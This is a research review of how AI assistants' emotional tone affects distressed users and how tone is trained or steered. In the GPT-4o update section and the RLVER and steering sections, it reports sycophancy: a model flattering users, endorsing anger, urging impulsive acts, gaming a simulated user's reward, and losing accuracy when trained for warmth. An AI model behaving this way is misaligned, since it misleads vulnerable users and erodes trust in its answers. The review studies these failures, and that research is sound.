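Speaking slightly slower and pausing a few times can lengthen a spoken answer by about half. A 60-word answer takes 20 seconds at 180 words a minute. At 140 words a minute with four one-second pauses, it takes about 30 seconds. The pauses may matter more than the slower words, because they let the listener absorb one point before the next.

Gracie waited for at least a second of silence before processing what a student had said. A shorter wait makes an assistant more likely to interrupt people who have paused to think, but a longer one can make it seem slow or absent.

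In *Listening and Mirroring*, Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested a virtual-reality counselor with 20 participants, several of whom complained that it interrupted them. It began its replies an average of 1.54 seconds after the software had finalized the user's words, yet one participant said it had started talking "while i paused to think," and another felt rushed. The counselor's wording was often kind, but that doesn't help much when it interrupts the user.

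Readers of text set their own speed, but a message can still ask too much of them at once. Here are two replies to someone whose bank card has been stolen:

- "Freeze the card in the app, call the bank's fraud line, check the past week's payments, change your PIN and report the theft to the police."
- "Freeze the card in the app first. Tell me when that's done, and we'll do the rest."

The second version is easier to follow in a panic, but it leaves four pieces of advice for later, and a user who freezes the card and closes the window will never see them. Slowing down a written reply often changes its content. Splitting the first version into five short numbered steps would slow it down without removing any of the advice.

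Questions affect pace because each one gives the user something to do. Gomez's counselor asked one follow-up question at a time. Quan and colleagues tested an agent that first explored the situation, then acknowledged the feeling, and then gave advice, all within ten turns. Half of its sessions lasted less than three minutes, so asking first didn't have to take long.

Ye, Phang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Empathy*, added voice to a therapy app because speaking might be easier than typing for someone upset. Users rated hearing the replies read aloud at 64 out of 100 for usefulness but rated speaking their own messages at 55. Some couldn't get the microphone to work, and others were used to typing.

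None of these studies changed pace alone and measured distress afterwards. The advice to slow down for a frightened user still comes mainly from clinical practice.

### A robot that tracks both sides of the conversation

*Closing the Affective Loop* (Pang, Kennington and Kawahara, 2026) tested a small robot, Misty II, as a sympathetic listener. The system used a camera and a word list to estimate the user's emotion, and it also estimated the emotion in the robot's own last words and movements. A language model received these estimates and wrote a reply of no more than 15 words. The comparison version received only what the user had said.

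Five people talked to each version for five minutes. They rated the full system slightly higher overall, at 5.10 against 4.75 out of 7. Their average agreement that they felt better afterwards was also higher, at 4.8 against 4.0, a total difference of four points across the five people. But they felt slightly less well understood by the full system. The researchers reported no significance tests.

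The more striking result is a measure called distress recovery, which rose from 15 to 34. To calculate it, the researchers took every turn in which the user's words scored as unpleasant and checked how much less unpleasant the next turn was:

recovery = unpleasantness of this turn − unpleasantness of the next turn

With the full system, every unpleasant turn led to a less unpleasant one, compared with 72 percent of unpleasant turns with the simpler version.

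This doesn't mean people became less distressed. If a user says "My grandmother died" and then "Yes, on Sunday," the second remark has no sad words, so the user appears to have recovered. The score also depends on where people start, because someone who tells a sadder story has more room to improve. With the full system, users' words became very slightly less pleasant from one turn to the next across all turns, pleasant and unpleasant.

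The robot's arousal moved in the direction of the user's state in about 54 percent of turns with each version, while the figure for valence rose from 46 to 60 percent, so the robot didn't work by matching arousal either. Gracie also followed valence and didn't adjust for arousal. Two small studies can't establish a rule, but neither supports matching how agitated a user is.

### Attuned words and copied gestures

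Gomez and colleagues tested the effects of a virtual counselor's words and body language separately. Each participant had four short conversations with it in virtual reality, answering moderately personal questions of the kind psychologists use to help strangers become friends. In two conversations, the counselor's prompt told it to validate feelings and pick up on details of what the person had said. In the other two, it was neutral and businesslike. In one conversation of each kind, it copied the participant's smiles, lowered brows, head tilts and slouching, usually two to four seconds later.

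The table gives the average empathy ratings.

| | No copying | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 42.0 | 46.8 |
| Attuned wording | 50.9 | 51.7 |

Attuned wording made the counselor seem significantly more empathetic (p = 0.013), but copying did not (p = 0.27). Copying may have made it seem a little more human, though that result narrowly missed significance. Participants' comments suggest why wording mattered. One liked that the counselor "used specific words I used," which is evidence of listening that tilting its head can't provide.

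The system could copy only what people did, and some hardly moved. The experiment is also a weak test of emotional mirroring, because the participants weren't upset and copying someone's posture is very different from copying their panic. The attuned prompt allowed reassurance and praise, so it changed more than tone.

### Avatars that overreact

Ye and colleagues built their app around a form of therapy in which people comfort their childhood selves. Users made an avatar from an old photo of themselves, then typed or spoke to a virtual therapist. A program classified the emotion in each message, and the child avatar mirrored it. The therapist avatar was designed to respond calmly to unpleasant emotions, though a caption in the paper describes both avatars as turning sad.

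Sixteen people without a clinical diagnosis used the app for eight days. Many liked seeing the child respond, and one said it made them want to keep talking. Others found its reactions exaggerated. One user called an intense fearful pose "weird and unexpected." The avatars sometimes reacted to messages that expressed no emotion.

The design made overly strong reactions likely because the program sorted messages into categories such as sad or fearful and played a preset animation for each, so mild worry and terror could produce the same pose. The program was about 95 percent accurate in earlier tests, but at that rate a user who sends 40 messages will still see about two wrong reactions. Ye and colleagues suggest toning down the animations and adding a button for "This doesn't match how I feel."

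Users generally reported better moods, and 14 of the 16 endorsed the app as a way to manage their emotions. The study had no control group, so the improvement could have come from the exercises, the attention or taking 20 minutes a day to reflect.

### Steering toward a calmer or livelier state

An assistant can also set its tone to guide the user toward a particular emotional state. Quan's agent chose a target level of emotion and adjusted the pace, energy, pitch and pauses of its voice to match. A colored background and a pulsing avatar followed the same target, and the pulse slowed when the aim was calm. The agent would speak more slowly to an anxious user and in a livelier voice to a dejected one.

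Users' ratings moved in roughly those directions. When users began a session anxious, their valence rose by 1.9 points on a nine-point scale and their arousal fell by 0.5. When they began dejected, valence rose by 1.2 points and arousal rose by 0.8. Ratings barely changed for users who were already happy.

These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret, because all 19 participants used the same agent. Extreme ratings also tend to be less extreme the second time, whatever happens in between. That alone would make anxious people look calmer and dejected people livelier. Participants could also turn the speech off, so the improvements can't all be attributed to the voice.

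Understanding the user's situation correctly seems to have mattered more than the choice of strategy. The agent chose among four strategies, such as changing the situation or seeing it differently, and none worked detectably better than the rest. But users' valence fell by an average of 0.27 points in sessions where they had to correct the agent's understanding, and rose by 0.56 in the others.

In *Adaptive Interaction Style Modulation via Reinforcement Learning and Prompted Language Generation*, Tamantini, Beraldo and colleagues propose a robot that learns each user's preferred tone by trial and error. The robot would pick a neutral or an enthusiastic style, then check whether the user's mood had held steady or improved. If so, it would count the style as a success and tend to use it more.

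If an upset user calmed down unaided, though, the robot would record that as a success for whichever style it was using. The researchers have tested only whether GPT-4 can write in both styles, using ten sample remarks and no users. One remark was an imagined user's request for a moment to catch their breath, and the enthusiastic version replied that they were doing great.

### Why chatbot messages eased anger and fear

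Reports in July 2026 that chatbots soothe anger and fear better than people do were based on a paper in the journal *Emotion*. The paper's five studies involved 1,233 participants, according to the University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026). The studies compared comforting messages written by people with ones from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for situations such as missing a promotion or coming home to a messy shared house.

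For anger and fear, participants found the chatbots' messages more supportive and felt more positive after reading them. For sadness, the two kinds of message worked equally well. Nobody told participants who had written the messages, though many guessed correctly.

Tone seems to explain little of the advantage. The preprint *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On* describes an experiment with 196 people in which validation didn't account for the difference. Another experiment, with 188 people, pointed to specific, usable suggestions, such as a breathing technique or the steps for seeing a problem differently. These helped whether they came from a person or a chatbot.

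The findings don't justify telling users to "take a breath," because the messages responded to situations that would upset most people and explained what to do. Validation can still be useful, since the listeners who successfully reframed events in Nils and Rimé's study had validated first.

The messages weren't adaptive either, since they responded to a situation and not to how a particular reader was reacting to it. The same is true of the replies about verbal harassment that people read in *Empathy on Demand* (2026). People felt more heard by language models than by human experts (5.4 versus 4.2), and more able to cope after reading the models' replies.

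People may still want support to come from a person. Researchers interviewed in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) found that people rated AI's empathetic replies more highly but generally chose human ones. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), 944 people shared their feelings in live conversations with either a human or an AI. The AI did better only among people who had chosen it, although talking to it also shifted the preferences of others. A developer who tests tone only on volunteers who already like chatbots could therefore overestimate how well it works for other people.

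### Effects over several weeks

Most of these experiments measure feelings within minutes. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) studied AI support after minor everyday upsets and acknowledge that they don't know how long its effects last.

The largest trial to vary a chatbot's manner over a longer period came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in 2025. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* describes it alongside a companion study that analyzed real ChatGPT conversations. Cathy Mengying Fang and her colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, making nine groups of about 109.

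At first, people using either voice seemed less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people using text. That advantage shrank among people who used ChatGPT heavily, especially with the neutral voice. In every group, people who spent more time with it each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

Participants chose how long to talk to the voice the researchers assigned them, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. The result for heavy users of the neutral voice has the same weakness, but it is still a reason not to assume that a cool, even manner is harmless over time. Neither voice was designed to become calmer or livelier as the user's mood changed, so the trial can't show whether adapting would have helped.

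A later trial by Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Self-help AI psychological counseling system based on large language models*, compared humanlike and less humanlike versions of a counseling chatbot. The humanlike version reduced loneliness more, while the other reduced stress more. This would fit the idea that loneliness and stress call for different tones, but a humanlike chatbot differs from a less humanlike one in many ways besides tone.

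Letting people choose a chatbot's reply style hasn't shown a clear benefit so far. In *Moodie* (2026), a study of people with a fear of missing out, some participants spent a week with a chatbot whose reply style they could switch, while others used ordinary GPT-4o. Both groups reported less of this fear, less self-blame and less rumination, and the switchable chatbot had no detectable advantage. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage.

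The evidence on relationships is mixed. Barratt (2026), in *chatbot vs random human which is better*, reported on an experiment led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia in which a random human still seemed to be better company than a chatbot. The headline of *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) captures the worry that a chatbot can improve someone's mood while weakening their ties to other people, which would look like a success in a trial that measured only mood.

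People also change how they talk to an assistant. Over two weeks, messages to Quan's agent became about 3 percent shorter each day, while its helpfulness ratings rose slightly. Some users had learned that a few words were enough, but one was sharing less because the advice had become repetitive. An assistant that treated short messages as a sign of calm would misread both kinds of user.

### Mirroring against steadiness

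None of these studies randomly assigned distressed users to either an assistant that mirrored their arousal or one that stayed steadier. Jonsson and colleagues came closest, but the voice they matched to upset drivers was itself subdued. The claims that a mirroring assistant worsens panic and that a steady one relieves it are therefore still predictions.

A simple trial could settle the matter. Researchers could recruit people who were upset about something with low stakes, such as a quarrel or a missed deadline, and randomly assign them to one of three assistants. All three would name the user's feeling accurately and give the same facts and advice. The first would match the user's level of arousal, the second would show about 60 percent of it, and the third would show the same low level in every reply. Users would rate their distress before the conversation, straight after it and the next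 day, and say whether they had felt understood.

The main practical obstacle is size. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual threshold, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

people per group = 15.7 / (difference in standard deviations)²

Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation requires about 63 people per group. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is more plausible for a change of tone alone, requires about 390 per group, or nearly 1,200 for the three assistants. Only five people met the robot, but a company with millions of users could recruit the larger sample quickly. The experiment would have to exclude emergencies such as chest pain, because nobody in that situation should be given a frantic assistant as a test.

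Until someone runs such a trial, developers have to choose a default by asking which mistake would be easier to correct. If a steady assistant seems cold, the user can say so, and it can be warmer in the next message. But a panicking user will have trouble noticing that the assistant's tone is becoming more panicked along with them. That favors a steady default for people in distress, provided the assistant names what they are feeling.

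## Training and steering an assistant's tone

A developer may want an assistant to stay steady with distressed users while still naming what the users feel. The main methods for achieving this differ in what the developer supplies and what changes as a result.

| Method | What the developer supplies | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Written instructions | The text the model reads before each conversation |
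| Fine-tuning | Example replies in the chosen tone | The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) |
| Preference training | People's ratings of replies or choices between them | The weights |
| Reinforcement learning against a score | A program that scores replies or whole conversations | The weights |
| Activation steering | Texts that show the tone and texts that don't | The model's internal activity as it writes |

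### Instructions and example replies

A system prompt is the easiest method to try and to undo. But it applies to every conversation, so a blanket instruction can overcorrect, as one about users' names did. A developer can add conditions, such as "if the user is upset and little is at stake, name the feeling once, then answer," but the model still has to detect when a user is upset.

Instructions also seem to shape the overall course of a conversation more effectively than they change how a model reacts to each message. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, had GPT-4o write both sides of counseling conversations, 100 with an ordinary prompt and 100 with each of several more detailed ones. When the prompt described how recovery should unfold, patients started to recover 38 percent of the way through instead of 26 percent, closer to the 56 percent in real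 peer-support chats. But when the prompt included instructions to vary the counseling techniques more, the two most common techniques still made up 79 percent of the counselor's turns, compared with 35 percent in the real chats.

Fine-tuning on rewritten replies starts with user messages and accurate answers. A person or a model rewrites each answer in the chosen tone, keeping every fact and recommendation. Training on these rewrites then makes the model more likely to produce the rewritten wording. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a broader version called character training, in which developers curate demonstrations of how a model should and shouldn't behave.

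The model learns whatever the examples have in common, whether or not the developer intended it. If all 5,000 examples open with a line of sympathy, the model will probably offer sympathy to someone converting a file. The training set therefore needs many examples of calm users getting plain answers. Rewriters can also add new claims to the examples, and the model will learn to make those too. Even careful tone training can affect accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that models they fine-tuned for warmth became less reliable.

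### Preference training and the GPT-4o update

In preference training, people compare replies and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each reply a score, and the usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model scores response A one point higher than response B, the formula predicts that 73 percent of people will prefer A. Reinforcement learning then uses these scores to train the assistant. The reward model learned from which responses people chose, so its scores don't measure whether those responses helped them.

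The best-documented failure of this kind is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it trains models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

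A small example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. A user writes, "My business partner is cutting me out. I'm quitting tonight." One reply acknowledges the alarm and suggests finding out what happened first. It scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on predicted thumbs-up. The other agrees that the partner is a traitor and tells the user to walk out, and it scores 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward depends on how much weight each signal gets:

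| Weight on main signal and thumbs | Cautious reply | Agreeing reply |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.68 | 0.74 |

With the last set of weights, training favors the agreeing reply, although nobody decided to reward agreement.

User approval is a risky training signal for emotional conversations because the person rating the reply is the one it sided with. They also rate it within seconds, before they have acted on it or learned whether it was right about their situation. Asking outsiders to rate the replies wouldn't fully solve the problem, since ordinary readers often fail to notice when a reply endorses the user's view. Besides flattering people, the updated GPT-4o validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI.

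OpenAI's tests before launch missed this. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably helped cause the problem, so the trial was unlikely to expose it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy.

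The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to block launches over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, announce subtle changes and list known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had promised to change its training and system prompts and add more guardrails for honesty. OpenAI did not commit in either statement to stop using thumbs-up data as a reward.

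### Rewards from a simulated user's feelings

Users usually give a thumbs-up to a single reply, but a reply that pleases them can still send the conversation in a bad direction. Researchers have tried to reward whole conversations by simulating the user. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 scenarios such as academic stress and quarrels with friends.

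Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays the user. It gets a persona, a background, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply it reasons about how this person would feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the next message. The conversation lasts up to ten turns but ends early if the score falls to zero. The reward is simple:

reward = final emotion score / 100

In one version of the training, the model has several conversations from the same starting point. If they end with scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, the average is 50, so training makes the replies in the two conversations above the average more likely and those in the two below it less likely.

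The model's average final score on a separate set of scenarios rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations ending below 10 fell from 76 to 9 percent. This version wrote out its reasoning before each reply. Without that step, the same training method reached a score of 61.7, and models tended to settle on stock lines such as "I'm here for you."

The researchers call these rewards "verifiable" because the simulator gives reasons for each change in the score, but nobody has verified that a real person would feel that way. They also told the model that it was chatting with a friend and should improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. Accuracy is not directly part of either this goal or the reward.

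Praise and "deep empathy" became much more common during training, while advice remained rare. The researchers' definition of deep empathy includes self-disclosure that agrees with the user's view, so some of the increase could be endorsement of what users said. It also includes stories about the supporter's own life, which an assistant would have to make up.

By default, DeepSeek-V3 also played the user in the test, so the model may have learned to score well with DeepSeek-V3 in particular. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the model with their own method, CARE, using three other judges. The table gives scores on the original test and on the role-play benchmark EQ-Bench 3.

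| Test and judge | Untrained model | RLVER | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 46.5 | 91.4 |
| Original test, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 53.1 | 98.9 |
| Original test, GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 65.0 | 96.5 |
| EQ-Bench 3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.5 | 44.2 | 55.9 |
| EQ-Bench 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 44.0 | 59.6 |
| EQ-Bench 3, GPT-5.5 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 37.7 |

On the original test, RLVER still showed an improvement with new judges, but a smaller one. On EQ-Bench 3, the improvement almost disappeared. The model seems to have learned mainly how to cheer up one kind of simulated user.

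### Rewards that change during the conversation

CARE replaces the single emotion score with a new rubric for each turn. The rubric covers three areas: understanding the situation, validating the feeling and helping the user move forward. A separate model reads the conversation so far, writes specific criteria for each area and assigns weights that add up to 1. An LLM judge scores the reply on the criteria, and the reward is the weighted average of those scores.

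Suppose a reply scores 0.6 for understanding, 0.8 for validation and 0.4 for moving forward. Early in the conversation, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, its weighted score is 0.66. Once the user starts asking what to do, the weights might become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the same reply would score 0.52. This change in weights fits the clinical advice to acknowledge first and reframe second.

The rubric writer learned first from 1,500 example rubrics, then from 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. When trained only on the examples, it gave the most weight to understanding, regardless of the user's emotion. After training on the comparisons, it favored validation in the early turns and understanding from about the eighth turn. In a blind comparison, 15 annotators with psychology-related backgrounds chose CARE's reply 51.5 percent of the time, RLVER's 24.6 percent, and another method's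 23.9 percent.

On 166 new pairs of replies, the rubrics gave the higher score to the reply people preferred only 59 percent of the time. They tied the two replies 12 percent of the time and favored the other reply in the rest. CARE's near-perfect results on the original test may therefore show that simulated users are easy to satisfy.

Training a model with users who are harder to please doesn't necessarily help. When Wang and colleagues used more reserved users, who accepted 33 percent of the model's approaches instead of 52 percent, the best model scored only 66.4. It also did worse when the researchers tested it on the harder users. A model that nearly always fails gets few examples of success to learn from.

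Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, address this by adjusting which users the model practices on. They vary how readily users open up, how strongly they express distress and how much they trust the assistant, which gives 24 kinds of user. The training then favors those with whom the model succeeds about half the time:

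practice value = 1 − 2 × |success rate − 0.5|

A 50 percent success rate gives a value of 1, while 90 percent gives 0.2. The full method also revisits kinds of user it has seldom tried. It raised the average final emotion score of a newer model, Qwen3-8B, from 53.9 to 79.2, while ordinary RLVER training raised it to 72.0. Three people who didn't know which system they were rating gave the RLVER model 3.0 out of 4 and the model trained with the full method 3.5.

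One of their examples shows that a model trained with emotion rewards can still feed a user's anger. A simulated illustrator is upset that her partner dismisses her art, and demands that the assistant admit he is self-absorbed. The RLVER-trained model replies, "You are right. He ignored you by choice." This matches her hostility and states a guess about his motives as fact. Her emotion score falls from 40 to 10, while with the new model it rises to 98. The researchers chose the example, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The simulator penalized the endorsement, but a real user might have given it a thumbs-up.

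### Whether simulated people react like real ones

These rewards are only as good as the simulated reactions they are based on. Gong and colleagues compared ten sets of counseling dialogues to see whether simulated patients respond to their counselors as real people do. One set contained 1,300 real text chats between people seeking help and trained peer supporters. Two were partly real or performed by professionals, and models wrote the other seven, including three for the study.

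In the real chats, 67 percent of people finished in a positive mood. Two sets of synthetic patients came fairly close, at 61 and 78 percent, but another reached 88 percent, and a setup with separate models as patient and counselor reached only 7 percent. Synthetic patients also expressed a narrower range of emotions than real people, mostly self-doubt, fear and anxiety.

The researchers then measured, in bits, how much the counselor's expressed emotion helps predict the patient's next level of distress once the patient's current level is known. A result of zero means it doesn't help. They also adjusted for the stage of the conversation, since both speakers may become more cheerful towards the end without influencing each other.

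| | Real chats | GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | GPT-4o, more detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information in the counselor's emotion | 0.019 bits | 0.001 bits | 0.002 bits |
| Information in the counselor's technique | 0.039 bits | 0.007 bits | 0.013 bits |
| Average change in distress after a counselor's turn (0–1) | −0.041 | −0.009 | −0.009 |

The link between the counselor's emotion and the patient's distress was significantly weaker in every synthetic set than in the real chats. Detailed prompts barely helped, and three newer models did little better. Synthetic patients often seemed to recover at a set point in the conversation, regardless of what the counselor had just said. An assistant trained on such conversations could learn when people tend to cheer up without learning what helps them.

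The study didn't test RLVER's simulator, which may behave differently because it has to reassess its simulated feelings after every reply. This could make it overreact to tone. Even in the real chats, the link was tiny compared with the maximum of about 1.58 bits from knowing exactly which of three distress levels came next. A simulated user whose score jumps by ten points after one kind sentence probably exaggerates the effect of tone.

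The comparison is also limited because the real chats all come from one peer-support collection, and a language model labeled the emotions, so labeling mistakes could hide some of the influence. A counselor's emotion may also predict a patient's next message without causing it. A more direct test would give real people and simulated users the same facts in different tones and compare how their distress changes. Until a simulator passes a test like that, its score is a weak basis for making small adjustments to tone.

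### Rewarding the right intensity

Most of these rewards also have no upper limit on warmth. *Echo-N1* (2025), for example, adds a score for empathy to a score for sounding human, so a reply can always score higher by being more empathetic. CARE's definition of validation warns against exaggerated empathy but sets no target for intensity.

The following reward does, though it is only an illustration and none of the systems above uses it:

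reward = 1 − |reply intensity − target intensity| / 10

Suppose a user writes, "They passed me over AGAIN. I'm furious!!!" and a detector rates the message 8 out of 10 for arousal. The immediate stakes are low, so the earlier placeholder rule sets a target of 4.8. The ratings below are invented.

| Reply | Warmth | Intensity | Reward for warmth | Reward for hitting the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
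| "That's outrageous!! I'm furious for you!!!" | 9 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| "You're furious, and it makes sense that this hurts. Do you want to go over what happened, or plan what to ask your manager?" | 7 | 4 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

A reward for warmth scores the first reply higher, while a reward for closeness to the target scores the second higher. If the user had written just as excitedly about getting the promotion, the target would be 8, so an exuberant reply at 9 would score 0.90 and a subdued one at 4 would score 0.60.

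Like any measure of fit, the intensity score should count only the emotion a reply displays, not the emotion it names. If the detector's estimate of the user's arousal is off by 1.5 points, the target moves by 0.9, which is enough to reverse the order of two similar replies. A developer could ignore gaps of less than a point to avoid training the assistant on noise.

Matching the target intensity also isn't enough. "Your manager has never respected you," written at an intensity of 4.8, would receive the full reward of 1. The developer would need separate penalties for endorsement and false claims, and would have to keep the tone reward from outweighing them, since the thumbs signal may have outweighed similar checks in GPT-4o.

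### Adding a direction to the model's activity

Activation steering leaves the weights alone. As a model reads and writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers record these for texts with the desired tone and for other texts, average each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, or vector, that they can add while the model writes:

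new activations = old activations + strength × (average for the desired tone − average for other texts)

Suppose a model's activations consist of only two numbers, which average 0.6 and 0.2 for joyful texts and 0.2 and 0.3 for other texts. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the vector, 0.4 and −0.1. Adding the vector at a strength of 0.15 changes activations of 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.56 and 0.485. A negative strength makes the text less joyful.

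Persona vectors, which Anthropic described in 2025, apply this to character traits such as sycophancy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an automated process extracts the vector from just a written description of the trait. The developer uses the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

Steering has an adjustable numerical setting for intensity, which written instructions lack. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice changes in this setting. They built emotion vectors from about 54,000 Reddit comments, and 190 people rated the steered texts from 0 to 7. As steering strength rose from 0 to 0.35, perceived fear rose from 0.85 to 4.80 and joy from 2.57 to 3.83, while surprise hardly changed. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026)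 also found that stronger steering produced more intense emotion, as judged by GPT-4o.

Steering is not very precise. Steering towards anger also made the texts seem more disgusted and sad, and above a strength of about 0.15 they became harder to understand. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), texts steered towards joy averaged 8.45 out of 10 for coherence, but those steered towards anger averaged 2.43 and were often profane. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with prompting across many behaviors and found that coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. For most changes of tone, a developer would do better to start with a prompt.

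Steering can also change what the assistant endorses. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written. Adding the "happy," "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic. Subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher.

In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally suggested coincidence and a way to test the belief. Adding a little of the "loving" vector made it tell the user not to fear their "gift." Subtracting the "calm" vector made it swear, declare that the user was having a breakdown and tell them in capitals to see a psychiatrist. Turning up the "calm" vector to make an assistant steadier may therefore also make it more likely to agree with the user.

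Some researchers have tried to remove sycophantic agreement separately. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reused ready-made vectors for roles such as a skeptic and a judge. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that vectors for doubtful and scrutinizing roles reduced sycophancy 68 to 98 percent as much as purpose-built ones, without making the model less accurate when the user was right. But its own search in two small models found no usable direction for giving in under pressure. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a steering direction overlapped almost equally with sycophantic agreement and agreement with facts, so using it could also make a model resist a user who is correct.

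Developers can also use the vectors to monitor a model without changing its activity. When Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, they found a shift towards gloomier, less aroused emotions. The shift was much the same for neutral and difficult prompts, though somewhat larger for the difficult ones. Training that lowers arousal in all contexts may suit a panicking user but could make the assistant sound flat to someone who has just been promoted.

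## Can tone be trained without changing content?

Turning up the "loving" vector in Claude changed what it told a user about their paintings as well as how kindly it spoke. A developer can change tone alone only if three conditions hold. The model has to stay as accurate after training on the new tone as it was before. It has to represent tone and agreement separately enough for training or steering to change one without the other. And readers have to avoid drawing conclusions about the facts from the new tone. A model could meet the first two conditions and fail the third, for example by giving a correct warning about a gas leak so cheerfully that the user doesn't realize they should leave the house.

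### Five models trained to sound warmer

The best-known evidence on accuracy is Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026). They collected 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 replies to be warmer while keeping its exact meaning. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. The new models scored as warmer on SocioT Warmth, a weak automatic measure, and human raters also found them warmer.

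The researchers gave each model's original and warm versions the same questions, and GPT-4o graded the free-text answers.

| Test | What it covers | Average rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Requests to promote conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | Factual recall | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent, so an average rise of 7.4 points is large. The rises of 10 to 30 points in the abstract presumably come from the worst-affected models and conditions.

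The rewriting may have changed more than tone. Ibrahim and colleagues compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals, but even if all 50 preserved the content, as many as 6 percent of the rest might not have. Cheung and Yang checked 100 rewrites by hand in a similar project, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), and judged that 95 preserved the content.

The instructions, as reproduced by Shi and colleagues, also tell the model to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend" and to offer reassurance. In Chi's study, a model playing a friend endorsed users' stories more than a model playing a therapist did, so the accuracy loss might be smaller for a model trained to be warm in the way a therapist is.

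### Sad users and false beliefs

Next, Ibrahim and colleagues added a personal remark to each question. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| Remark added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness only | 11.9 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| The user's relationship with the model | 6.6 |
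| Admiration or deference only | 5.2 |

Sadness changed the gap significantly, but anger and happiness did not, so the warm models weren't reacting to just any emotional remark. Sad users are also the people developers are most likely to have in mind when they make an assistant warmer.

In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France. The warm models then had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals, or 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. In the same analysis, the gap was 6.8 points when the user did neither. On these figures, more than half of the extra errors would have happened anyway. Sycophancy can't explain those errors, because the user offered no view to agree with.

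### The control trained on cold replies

To test whether retraining on these conversations would raise error rates regardless of tone, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 percent of the comparisons.

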